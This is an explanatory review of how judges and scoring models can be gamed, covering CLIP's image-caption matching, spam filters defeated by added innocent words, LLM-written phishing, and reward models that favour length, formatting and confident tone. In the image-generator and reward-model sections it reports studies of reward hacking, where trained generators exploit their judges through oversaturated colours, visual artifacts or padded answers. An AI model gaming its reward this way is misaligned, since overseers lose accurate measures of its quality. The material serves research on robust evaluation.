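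For the scenes with simple shapes, the probes were right 96% of the time with images and 100% with captions. Someone who knew only which two colours were present could guess right half the time, so the 12% expected from guessing among all eight colours is too low a baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained networks to register colours without linking them to objects. Probes on those networks were right 66% of the time with images and 85% with captions. The probes on CLIP beat these scores, but by less than they beat 12%.

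A second experiment, which is harder to explain away, tested whether a single red sphere could be detected in images crowded with green spheres and red cubes. A list of the colours and shapes present would be the same with or without the red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, but matching the images to captions did no better than chance.

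#### How a cosine can ignore what both sides record

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an image is represented by (1, b, 0) and a caption by (1, 0, c). The first number stands for the colours and shapes present, which are the same for both captions. The value of b is +1 if the image shows an orange square and a blue triangle, and −1 if the colours are swapped. The value of c is set in the same way for the caption.

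The sum of products is 1·1 + b·0 + 0·c, which is 1 whatever b and c are. Both captions get a cosine of 0.5. A probe could read b from the image and c from the caption, but the cosine never multiplies b by c because they are in different positions.

Moving the caption's third number into second place fixes this. The caption becomes (1, c, 0) and the sum becomes 1 + bc, so the cosine is now 1 for the right caption and 0 for the wrong one.

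Koishigarina and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in CLIP. Their probes found object colours along different directions in the image and caption embeddings, with a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20. They then trained a single matrix to transform the caption embeddings before the comparison, using captions with swapped descriptions as wrong answers. This raised the similarity to between 0.65 and 0.78 without changing either of CLIP's networks.

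The table compares plain CLIP, CLIP with the matrix, and versions of CLIP in which training changed the networks themselves. The first three rows cover the computer-generated scenes, and the rest cover photographs.

| Test | Chance | CLIP | With matrix | Networks retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, colours swapped | 50% | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| Animals, first set | 50% | 53% | 97% | 100% |
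| Animals, second set | 50% | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| Photographs, attributes swapped | 50% | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| Photographs, relations swapped | 50% | 63% | 82% | 81% |
| Photographs, fluent captions with parts swapped | 50% | 62% | 74% | 75% |
| Photographs, words shuffled | 20% | 48% | 81% | 86% |

A matrix can't add information that the caption numbers lack, so the improvement must come from information CLIP had already recorded. This makes CLIP the clearest example of a readout gap. The correction is stronger evidence than a probe alone because it improves the score itself. The matrix is also small, with about 590,000 adjustable numbers for the simple shapes, compared with the 428 million that retraining the networks changes.

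The evidence is much stronger for computer-generated scenes than for photographs. For swapped attributes in photographs, the matrix raised accuracy only from 63% to 69%, and retraining the networks raised it only to 71%. Accuracy on photographs with fluent captions whose parts were swapped was 68% instead of 74% when the training captions came from a collection that resembled the tests less closely. CLIP's image numbers also become less informative as scenes contain more objects. The accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

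CLIP's training probably explains why the two networks record the information in different ways. A batch of random photographs rarely contains two that differ only in which object is orange and which is blue, so training does almost nothing to align this information across the two networks.

The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at naming the object in an image that contains only one. Tran and Rossetto cite a mathematical result that would help explain this trade-off. According to the result, one shared space can fully represent at most one of basic descriptions, which attribute belongs to which object, spatial relations and negation. If that's right, part of the problem is a representation gap in any judge that scores with a single cosine, and no matrix can remove all of it.

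Another solution is to let a network process the image and caption together. Yamada and colleagues found that models with this design were less prone to the purple-lemon error than models that compare two separate lists. The one model that showed almost no sign of the error was trained only to generate text. The models also differed in other ways, so the design may not be responsible.

### Training image generators against such judges

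Developers have used CLIPScore and other judges derived from CLIP as rewards for image generators. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the physical plausibility of objects, which such rewards often miss.

They trained Janus-Pro, an image generator, with three rewards, each in a separate run. HPS is a version of CLIP adjusted to predict which images people prefer. GDino uses an object detector to check whether the objects in the prompt appear in the image. ORM is a multimodal language model (it accepts images as well as text) trained to judge whether an image fits its prompt. A fourth run combined HPS and GDino.

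Each reward mostly improved the qualities it measured. Training with HPS produced vivid, oversaturated images that matched their prompts less well. Training with GDino or ORM produced plain scenes with centered objects, and these scored lower for beauty. Combining the rewards gave more balanced results, but all four runs produced artifacts such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

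Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair shared a prompt, and people had marked one as having artifacts and the other as free of them. The researchers checked which image scored higher under each of eight existing rewards and their own new reward, ArtifactReward.

| Reward | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53.5% |
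| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 41.6% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68.2% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39.6% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51.5% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 78.0% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 73.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 78.2% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80.5% |

None of the eight existing rewards penalised artifacts consistently. GDino and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, though they usually ranked the rest correctly. HPS never gave a tie, but it ranked the images hardly better than chance. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA more often gave the higher score to the image with artifacts, so training a generator to maximise them could increase artifacts.

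ArtifactReward uses a multimodal language model to judge whether an image contains artifacts. Its score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hong and colleagues used a program to improve the wording of the prompt, with about 200 example images, rather than retraining the model. When ArtifactReward scored one image higher than the other, it was right only slightly more often than UnifiedReward. Its main advantage was producing 2 ties, compared with UnifiedReward's 92.

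The researchers added ArtifactReward to each training run and tested the results on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores images. The table gives the realism scores for two sizes of Janus-Pro (higher is better).

| Training reward | Small model | Small, with ArtifactReward | Large model | Large, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
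| GDino | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

The small model's images became more realistic with every reward, even without ArtifactReward, although none of the other rewards reliably penalised artifacts. The large model started from a higher level, and its realism fell when it trained on HPS or GDino alone. Training it on HPS alone produced the study's clearest case of reward hacking. Its beauty score rose from 0.553 to 0.653, but its images also matched their prompts less well, and its overall WISE score fell from 0.469 to 0.451.

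ArtifactReward raised realism in every run and usually improved the match with the prompt. It also lowered the beauty scores of models trained with HPS, from 0.612 to 0.547 for the small model and from 0.653 to 0.582 for the large one. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colours. The improvement was less consistent on a second benchmark, which uses two other models as judges. On that benchmark, ArtifactReward raised the small model's visual quality score from 0.424 to 0.446 when added to HPS, but only from 0.448 to 0.449 when added to HPS and GDino.

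## Spam filters that weigh words separately

A spam filter judges messages whose senders can rewrite them until they get through. For years, the most popular filters that learned from examples gave each word a weight and added up the weights. Senders could therefore offset a sales pitch by adding innocent words.

### From word frequencies to a sum

A naive Bayes filter learns from messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, by counting how often each word occurs in each kind. It assumes that words occur independently of one another within each kind. That is false (hence "naive"), but it makes the odds that a message is spam easy to calculate:

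P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message) = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × product over words of P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + sum over words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Each word therefore has a fixed weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. A word that is 7.4 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail has a weight of 2, using natural logarithms. The filter blocks any message whose score exceeds a threshold.

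A maximum-entropy filter, which uses logistic regression, has the same form. Its log odds are a constant plus a weight for each word in the message. The two filters differ only in how they learn the weights. Naive Bayes calculates each weight from that word's frequencies alone, so it counts the evidence twice if two words always appear together. The maximum-entropy filter adjusts all the weights at once to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

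### Innocent words cancel a sales pitch

Suppose a filter has weights for only four words, 2 each for "discount" and "watches" and −2 each for "agenda" and "minutes". Every message starts at −1 because legitimate mail is more common, and the filter blocks any message that scores above 0. The pitch "discount watches" scores 3, so the filter blocks it. Adding "agenda" and "minutes" to the pitch lowers its score to −1, so it passes.

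Raising the weights of "discount" and "watches" to 3 would bring the longer message's score up to 1, and the filter would block it again, but adding one more innocent word would get it through. The filter would block a pitch regardless of the surrounding words only if the pitch outweighed all the innocent words in the vocabulary combined.

The other option is to give innocent words no weight. The pitch then scores 3 whatever innocent words surround it, but a colleague's note containing "discount" and "agenda" rises from −1 to 1, so the filter blocks it too. With a realistic vocabulary, no choice of weights lets innocent words get the colleague's note past the filter without also getting the pitch past it. This is a representation gap, and it affects both kinds of filter.

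### How many words it took

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how easily senders could exploit this. They trained both kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, with about 290,000 features, mostly words. They set each threshold so that the filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Some of these apparent errors arose because users mislabelled messages or disagreed about what counts as spam.

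With the best word list for each filter that required no feedback from it, a sender would have to add 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and 149 to get half past the maximum-entropy filter. If senders could see which test messages got through, they would need only 29 and 9 words, respectively, but finding those words took more than 60,000 test messages on average. Lowd and Meek estimated all these figures from average word weights.

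Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. Many spammers were already adding random words, so an unusual word had become a mild sign of spam.

The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was much easier to defeat with feedback because its weights were more extreme. On a scale where a total of −1 releases a typical blocked message, its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. A single word could therefore provide almost two thirds of the total needed. When the filter was trained to favour smaller weights, senders needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. Its accuracy on ordinary mail did not reliably predict how much spam it would let through once senders adapted, because that depends on the generator as well as the judge.

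Real filters may have been harder to attack. Graham-Cumming's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed the early evidence and concluded that such attacks were real but "either impractical or defeatable". Senders can't learn from a filter that gives them no feedback. Graham-Cumming also quoted the programmer Paul Graham, who argued that the most innocent words are the names and work terms in a person's own mail, which spammers can't know. Lowd and Meek's filters served all users alike, so they lacked this protection.

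### Retraining

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. They added innocent words to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, gave those messages extra weight in training and tested the new filters on 5,000 others. Before retraining, the attacks had reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for the maximum-entropy filter. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attacks.

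Retraining changes the weights, but the filter still adds them up. The words that spammers overused stop counting as signs of legitimate mail, and spammers can replace them with others. In this experiment, the new attacks took their words from the same lists as the retraining data, so retraining looked more effective than it would against a spammer with a new list. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that developers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

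### Judging a message by its worst part

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, changed the form of the filter instead. They divided each message into segments and treated it as spam if any segment was spam. A logistic regression scores each segment as before, but the filter then multiplies probabilities:

P(legitimate | message) = product over segments of P(legitimate | segment)

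The probability that a message is spam can therefore never be lower than that of its most suspicious segment. Innocent words can lower the probability only for the segment that contains them.

In the four-word example, suppose that one segment holds the words typical of spam and another holds the innocent ones. The segment with "discount watches" scores 3, a 95.3% probability of spam. If the other segment is empty, it scores −1, or 27%, and the whole message gets 96.5%. Adding "agenda" and "minutes" to the second segment lowers that to 95.3%, and more innocent words cannot lower it further. The same two words would lower the ordinary filter's estimate from 95.3% to 27%.

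Jorgensen and colleagues tried several ways of dividing messages, such as cutting each one in half or sorting its words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and neutral ones. They used 36,674 emails, always training the filters on earlier mail than they tested them on, and inserted up to 500 words typical of legitimate mail into half of the test spam. The table shows recall, the share of all spam that a filter caught, with the threshold set so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam.

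| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Segments: two halves | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Segments: three groups of words | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Because half of the spam was unaltered, a recall of 0.5 means naive Bayes missed almost all of the altered messages. Sorting the words into groups prevented most of this loss in recall. Cutting messages in half worked less well, since a long enough addition extends into both halves.

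The researchers also trained a logistic regression that used only words typical of spam. Added words had no effect on it, but it never caught more than 72.3% of spam. A filter that sums word weights can follow the rule "spam whatever surrounds it" if it ignores innocent words, but it will then miss roughly as much spam as this one did. The segmented filter can use innocent words as evidence and still limit their influence.

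Adding innocent words still has some influence, because a message with few of them is suspicious and adding some removes that clue. In an extreme test, Jorgensen and colleagues assumed a spammer who knew which words each filter used and added every innocent one to every spam message. Recall fell to 0.743 for the segmented filter with three groups of words and below 0.06 for the ordinary filters. The first figure is close to 0.757, the segmented filter's best recall when it kept only the group typical of spam, which suggests that the spammer had erased nearly all the evidence from the other groups. They considered every filter defeated for practical purposes.

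Another filter in the same study works with characters instead of words. It compresses each message twice, once with a model of spam and once with a model of legitimate mail, and chooses the model that gives the shorter result. Its recall fell to 0.627 when it read up to 10,000 bytes of each message. The compressed length is also a sum, over characters, so innocent text can offset a sales pitch here too.

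### Filtering as a game with costs

Spammers lose something by changing a message, if only because a pitch buried in other text sells less. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game in which each change lowers the spammer's score. In the simplest version, a spammer earns 20 points for each spam that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added. The best strategy is to add the fewest words that will get the message past the filter, and to leave the message alone if that would take more than 20.

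A filter that anticipates this has to estimate how likely spammers are to send each message after making their changes:

P(message seen | spam) = sum of P(original | spam) over every original that a spammer would turn into this message

The original may be the message itself, if the spammer had no reason to change it. In the four-word example, "discount watches agenda minutes" scores −1, and removing "agenda" would bring it back above the threshold, so it is just what a spammer would produce from "discount watches". A message with only "agenda" and "minutes" scores −5 and would pass without either word, so no spammer would have had a reason to add them. In the new filter, the effect of "agenda" depends on the rest of the message, so the filter is no longer a sum of separate weights.

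Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 after the spammer's best additions. The filter that anticipated the additions missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

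These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, that the spammer knows the original filter exactly, and that the spammer doesn't expect the filter to adapt. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. The defence also relies on spammers doing only the minimum needed to get past the filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns repeatedly, the two sides' strategies never stabilised. Words that spammers overused became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and then the words stopped being signs of spam. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

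### Filters built on language models

Newer filters use language models, which read words in context. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained seven filters, of both old and new designs, on about 57,000 text messages and tested them on 10,000 others. BERT, a language model, caught 98.9% of the spam and blocked 0.3% of the legitimate messages. Three filters that register only which words occur caught between 85% and 90% of the spam.

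The difference was much larger when the researchers made small visible changes to spam, such as misspelling a typical word. BERT still caught 94% to 97% of it, but the three older designs caught less than 20%. Two of these combine decision trees, which can represent rules such as "this pair of words is spam whatever else is present". This better scoring rule didn't help, because the input to these filters represents a misspelled word as a different word.

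BERT was vulnerable too, catching only 41% of spam when the researchers changed how characters were encoded in a way that people can't see on a phone. Extra training on altered messages protected filters against similar changes but much less against other types, so this looks more like a gap in what the filter learned than in what it could represent. Combining several different filters and blocking a message if any of them flagged it worked better. Like the rule about the worst segment, this stops a favourable judgment from cancelling an unfavourable one, but it also blocks more legitimate messages.

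Three messaging apps that people use did worse than the researchers' own BERT filter. They missed 8%, 24% and 27% of unaltered spam and wrongly flagged 4% to 13% of legitimate messages. When spam was altered in ways that survive delivery to a phone, the apps caught 40% to 73% of it, depending on the app and the type of change. Salman and colleagues sent every message from a new phone number to isolate the effect of the text. In normal use, phone networks also check a sender's history, so these figures probably understate how much spam the whole system stops.

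Other studies also found that language models make better filters but can still be fooled. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) reviews work in which large models matched or beat smaller ones trained specifically for the task. In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a filter based on the language model Mixtral stayed fairly accurate as spam changed over the years, while older designs became less accurate. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) found that filters based on GPT-2 and BERT worked well but were vulnerable to altered messages and to tampering with their training data.

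### Spam written by language models

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimated that by April 2025 language models were generating at least 51% of the spam in their data, and 14% of the emails that impersonate a colleague or business partner to steal money. A security company had detected these emails, so the shares could differ among emails that got through. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, and that their strategies had changed little.

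Better writing removes clues that some filters depend on. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors of phishing, fraud that tricks people into revealing passwords or taking other harmful actions. They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on text from language models than on human writing. The detector that did best on human-written phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on model-written phishing. The two sets of messages came from different sources, so authorship may not explain the whole drop.

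Part of the explanation may be that language models also make legitimate messages more persuasive. In human writing, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on every combination of persuasion techniques the researchers measured. In text from language models, that difference mostly disappeared or reversed. One leading detector also tended to miss phishing that didn't sound urgent. Among phishing messages that another leading detector recognised, urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in those the first detector missed than in those it caught.

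Some detectors do much better in their developers' own tests. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites one that identified 98.96% of phishing emails written by language models. Chen, Wu and colleagues' test was harder because they used the detectors as released, on data the developers had not reported using for training.

If a message gets past the filter, the recipient has to judge it. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports an experiment with 7,700 participants in which emails that a language model had tailored to each person got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing emails. The advantage was similar whether people or language models had written the generic emails, so personal details seem to have mattered more than polished writing.

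## Reward models that favour length and style

A filter that adds up word weights has limits that training can't remove. A reward model has far fewer of these limits because it reads the whole prompt and response in order and starts from a pretrained language model. Still, many reward models give higher scores to responses that are longer or more elaborately formatted, including wrong ones. Most of this bias is learned, and two reward models that start from the same language model can differ greatly in how much they favour style, depending on the comparisons they were trained on.

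### How length gets into the score

If the preferred response in a pair leads by d points, the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier assigns that preference a probability, σ(d). Training minimises the average of

loss = −log σ(d)

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2. If training adjusts only the final weights η, one step on a pair changes them by

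change in η = step size · (1 − σ(d)) · (φ(preferred) − φ(other))

The change is largest for pairs the model gets wrong. It raises the reward for every feature the preferred response has more of, whether or not that feature was the reason for the preference.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer response was preferred in three sets of comparisons. It was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, and in 59.6% of pairs from StackExchange, where technical answers were ranked by upvotes. The figure was 63.1% in RLCD, a set of conversations in which a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse response.

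Reinforcement learning exaggerates these small imbalances. A judge that registered only which response was longer would fit WebGPT best by scoring the longer one higher by log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points, which is a fair summary of the data. But by the formula from the earlier short/long example, a lead of 0.23 multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 300 when β = 0.04, the value that Singhal and colleagues used.

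The reward models had learned little besides length. Among eight responses to the same WebGPT question, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72, compared with 0.55 for StackExchange and 0.67 for RLCD. A high correlation means that little besides length affected the score. It doesn't prove that the preference for length was strong, since a score that depended only on length would have a correlation close to 1 even if the effect were small. The WebGPT model picked the preferred response 61.5% of the time, about six percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the longer one.

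Singhal and colleagues also followed individual pairs through training. For most pairs, the lead stayed near zero, so the model never learned to tell the two responses apart. In most of the pairs with large leads, the preferred response was the longer one. When the model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer response higher. Length seems so easy to learn that a small number of easy pairs dominate the result.

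### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then trained generators against these reward models. The average WebGPT answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, they sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. The average WebGPT reward had risen by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that, about 2%, remained when they compared answers of similar length. The share that remained was 27% for RLCD and 53% for StackExchange, where answers were already near the length limit before training.

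The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because few of the trained model's WebGPT answers were as short as the original ones. A second run with a KL penalty three times as strong kept the lengths closer together. The gain in that run was much smaller, and 15% of it remained after accounting for length. In both runs, most of the improvement in score came from longer answers.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula:

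reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. All responses of the same length fall into one equivalence class, so this judge can't distinguish an accurate answer from nonsense of the same length. The table shows how often language models used in place of human annotators preferred the result to the untrained generator's response.

| Method | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
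|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Training on length alone, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| No training, longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons did about as well as a formula that counts tokens.

The stand-in annotators may have favoured long responses, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses gave longer outputs on average than training on length alone, but those outputs did much worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the generator had to reach the target length with more descriptive writing. If so, descriptiveness is another quality that improved without being rewarded. A more mundane possibility is that the longest of eight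 is often a rambling outlier, while the reward formula penalises overshooting the target length.

### Right answers in plain clothes

Controlling for length is easy, by comparing responses of equal length, but other aspects of style need a purpose-built test. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes correct and incorrect responses to each prompt in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. GPT-4o generated most of both the correct and the incorrect responses. Earlier benchmarks often took the better response from a stronger model and the worse one from a weaker model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the stronger model's style.

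In one example, a correct response describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the response wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong response, with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the correct response a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the short wrong one and a 45.5% chance against the long one.

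The correct and incorrect responses each come in three styles, so every prompt yields nine comparisons. In the three Easy comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style. In the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the incorrect response is more elaborate. A judge that ignored style would score about the same at each difficulty level.

Of nearly 40 reward models, the one with the best overall average scored 89.0% on Easy comparisons, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. It found the correct response about three times out of four when the styles matched, but a more elaborate style on the wrong response lowered its accuracy to slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. On Hard comparisons in maths and code it scored 28.4% and 30.7%, so it preferred the elaborate wrong answer more than two thirds of the time. A few models showed the opposite bias, including SOLAR,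 which scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard.

Giving correctness its own score did not solve the problem. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a very large reward model, rates correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness ratings for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily in maths and code. The ratings differed clearly only on safety prompts, where one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies.

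Some evidence suggests that the bias carries over to generators. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models trained on different sets of comparisons, and the generators trained against them. Generators depended less on style when their reward models did better on Hard chat comparisons. Four models is a small sample, and the correlation between reward model scores and the generators' performance on maths, code and safety tasks was moderate and uncertain (0.55, p = 0.07).

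Researchers have found that reward models respond to many other surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) looks at paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the wrong responses in a test set slightly more polite, and one reward model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. The preference for jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured is another example.

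Benchmarks can contain such features too. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that in maths problems from *RewardBench*, the most widely used test of reward models, the preferred answer often puts its final result in a box while the rejected answer puts it under a heading. A reward model could do well on those problems by favouring answers with boxed results.

### Reward models of 2025 and 2026

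The best recent reward models have largely overcome this bias on *RM-Bench*, but many others have not. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | *RM-Bench* |
| Tulu 3, Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | *SteerRM* |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on a public dataset | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | *Patterning in Practice* |
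| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| The same, with more training pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |

The models in the first row and the last two rows all start from Llama 3.1 8B, so training data can explain why Hard accuracy doubled, but network design can't. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, began with a public collection of comparisons and expanded it to 26 million pairs. Human annotators reviewed a small part of the data, using search engines to check facts and running code to see whether it worked. Language models labelled much of the rest, using the human decisions as examples, and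 a filter kept pairs whose labels agreed with reward models trained on the reviewed data.

In an earlier version of the project, a model trained with 12 million additional unchecked pairs was no better than one trained on the small starting set alone. The base model also matters. Training on the same 26 million pairs produced a Hard score of 70.1% with Qwen3 8B and 86.5% with Llama 3.1 8B.

In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026) trained a new reward model on the public collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues had started from, and it scored 42.4% on Hard comparisons. A developer who uses ordinary public data today will therefore probably still get a model that favours length and style. The six open reward models that Sun and colleagues tested, all based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored between 33.9% and 53.7% on Hard comparisons and between 73% and 76% when the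 styles matched.

More recent results mostly report only the average of the three levels. In June 2026 the best figure in *Skill-RM* (2026) was still 92.8%, for Skywork-Reward-V2. A system that has a language model reason about each response scored 91.5%.

A reward model can score highly on this test and still be influenced by length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). Padding shouldn't change how often a reward model prefers the correct answer to the wrong one.

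None of the five reward models reliably chose the correct answer regardless of length. An older model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long responses, and seem to have overcorrected.

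The preference is at least weaker than it used to be. On everyday prompts, the absolute correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt averaged 0.10 across the five models. It was 0.55 to 0.72 in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, although the prompts and the method of measuring correlation may differ.

Fein and colleagues found other preferences that better data had not removed. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Training against such a judge can reward a generator for sounding certain. The reward models also tended to reward or penalise writing typical of particular language models. This effect was weak on average, with correlations of about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4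 for some language models.

### When length is worth something

Long answers are sometimes better because they contain more information. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may reflect how informative a response is, in which case a generator should be rewarded for it. Fein and colleagues cite research that treats length bias as a mixture of how desirable a response is and how much information it holds, rather than as a mere accident of the data.

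The objection has some force against the chat section of *RM-Bench*, where a Hard comparison may set a correct summary of about 40 tokens against a detailed answer of about 400 that contains a factual error. A reader who wanted the detail might reasonably choose the longer answer, depending on how serious the error was. The objection doesn't justify the low scores in maths and code, where a program had established that one answer was right and the other wrong.

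This also makes a correlation between length and score poor evidence of bias. One of the newer models in Fein and colleagues' study had a correlation of 0.27 across a broad benchmark, even though it was among those that penalised padding in the maths test. Longer responses in the benchmark may have been better on average. Fein and colleagues therefore accept that a reward model can take length into account, as long as length alone never makes it prefer an incorrect response. Developers can test for this wherever they can check the answers.

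### Scores from a language model's own probabilities

Developers can also get a reward model without adding a scoring layer. The solution to the penalised training objective gives the trained generator π in terms of the reward, and solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Any language model trained by DPO is therefore also an *implicit* reward model. It scores a response by how much more probable that response has become since training began. An *explicit* reward model uses the separate scoring layer described earlier, η·φ.

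Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same network and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss. But Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit models depend much more than explicit ones on the exact words of a response.

Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement. The reference model answers "yes" or "sure" with 30% probability each, and "no" or "nope" with 20% each. We train it to prefer "yes" to "no", adjusting only the output layer. Training might double the weight of "yes" and halve that of "no". After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 100%, "yes" has 50%, "no" has 8.3%, "sure" has 25% and "nope" has 16.7%.

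An implicit reward model can fit its training pairs perfectly and still have only 50% accuracy on words it has not seen, because every comparison between two unseen words is a tie. Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token responses when the network's internal representations stay fixed. For example, if training on "yes" and "no" lowers the probabilities of "sure" and "nope" by a sixth each, their implicit scores are equal, and more training on "yes" and "no" will never separate them.

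An explicit model can do better. The step given earlier changes η in the direction of φ("yes") − φ("no"), so the score of "sure" rises if its internal representation is closer to φ("yes") than to φ("no"). The explicit model relies on this similarity, and language models usually represent words of similar meaning in similar ways. The theorem guarantees that the model will eventually rank a new pair correctly if the direction that best separates the training pairs also separates the new one.

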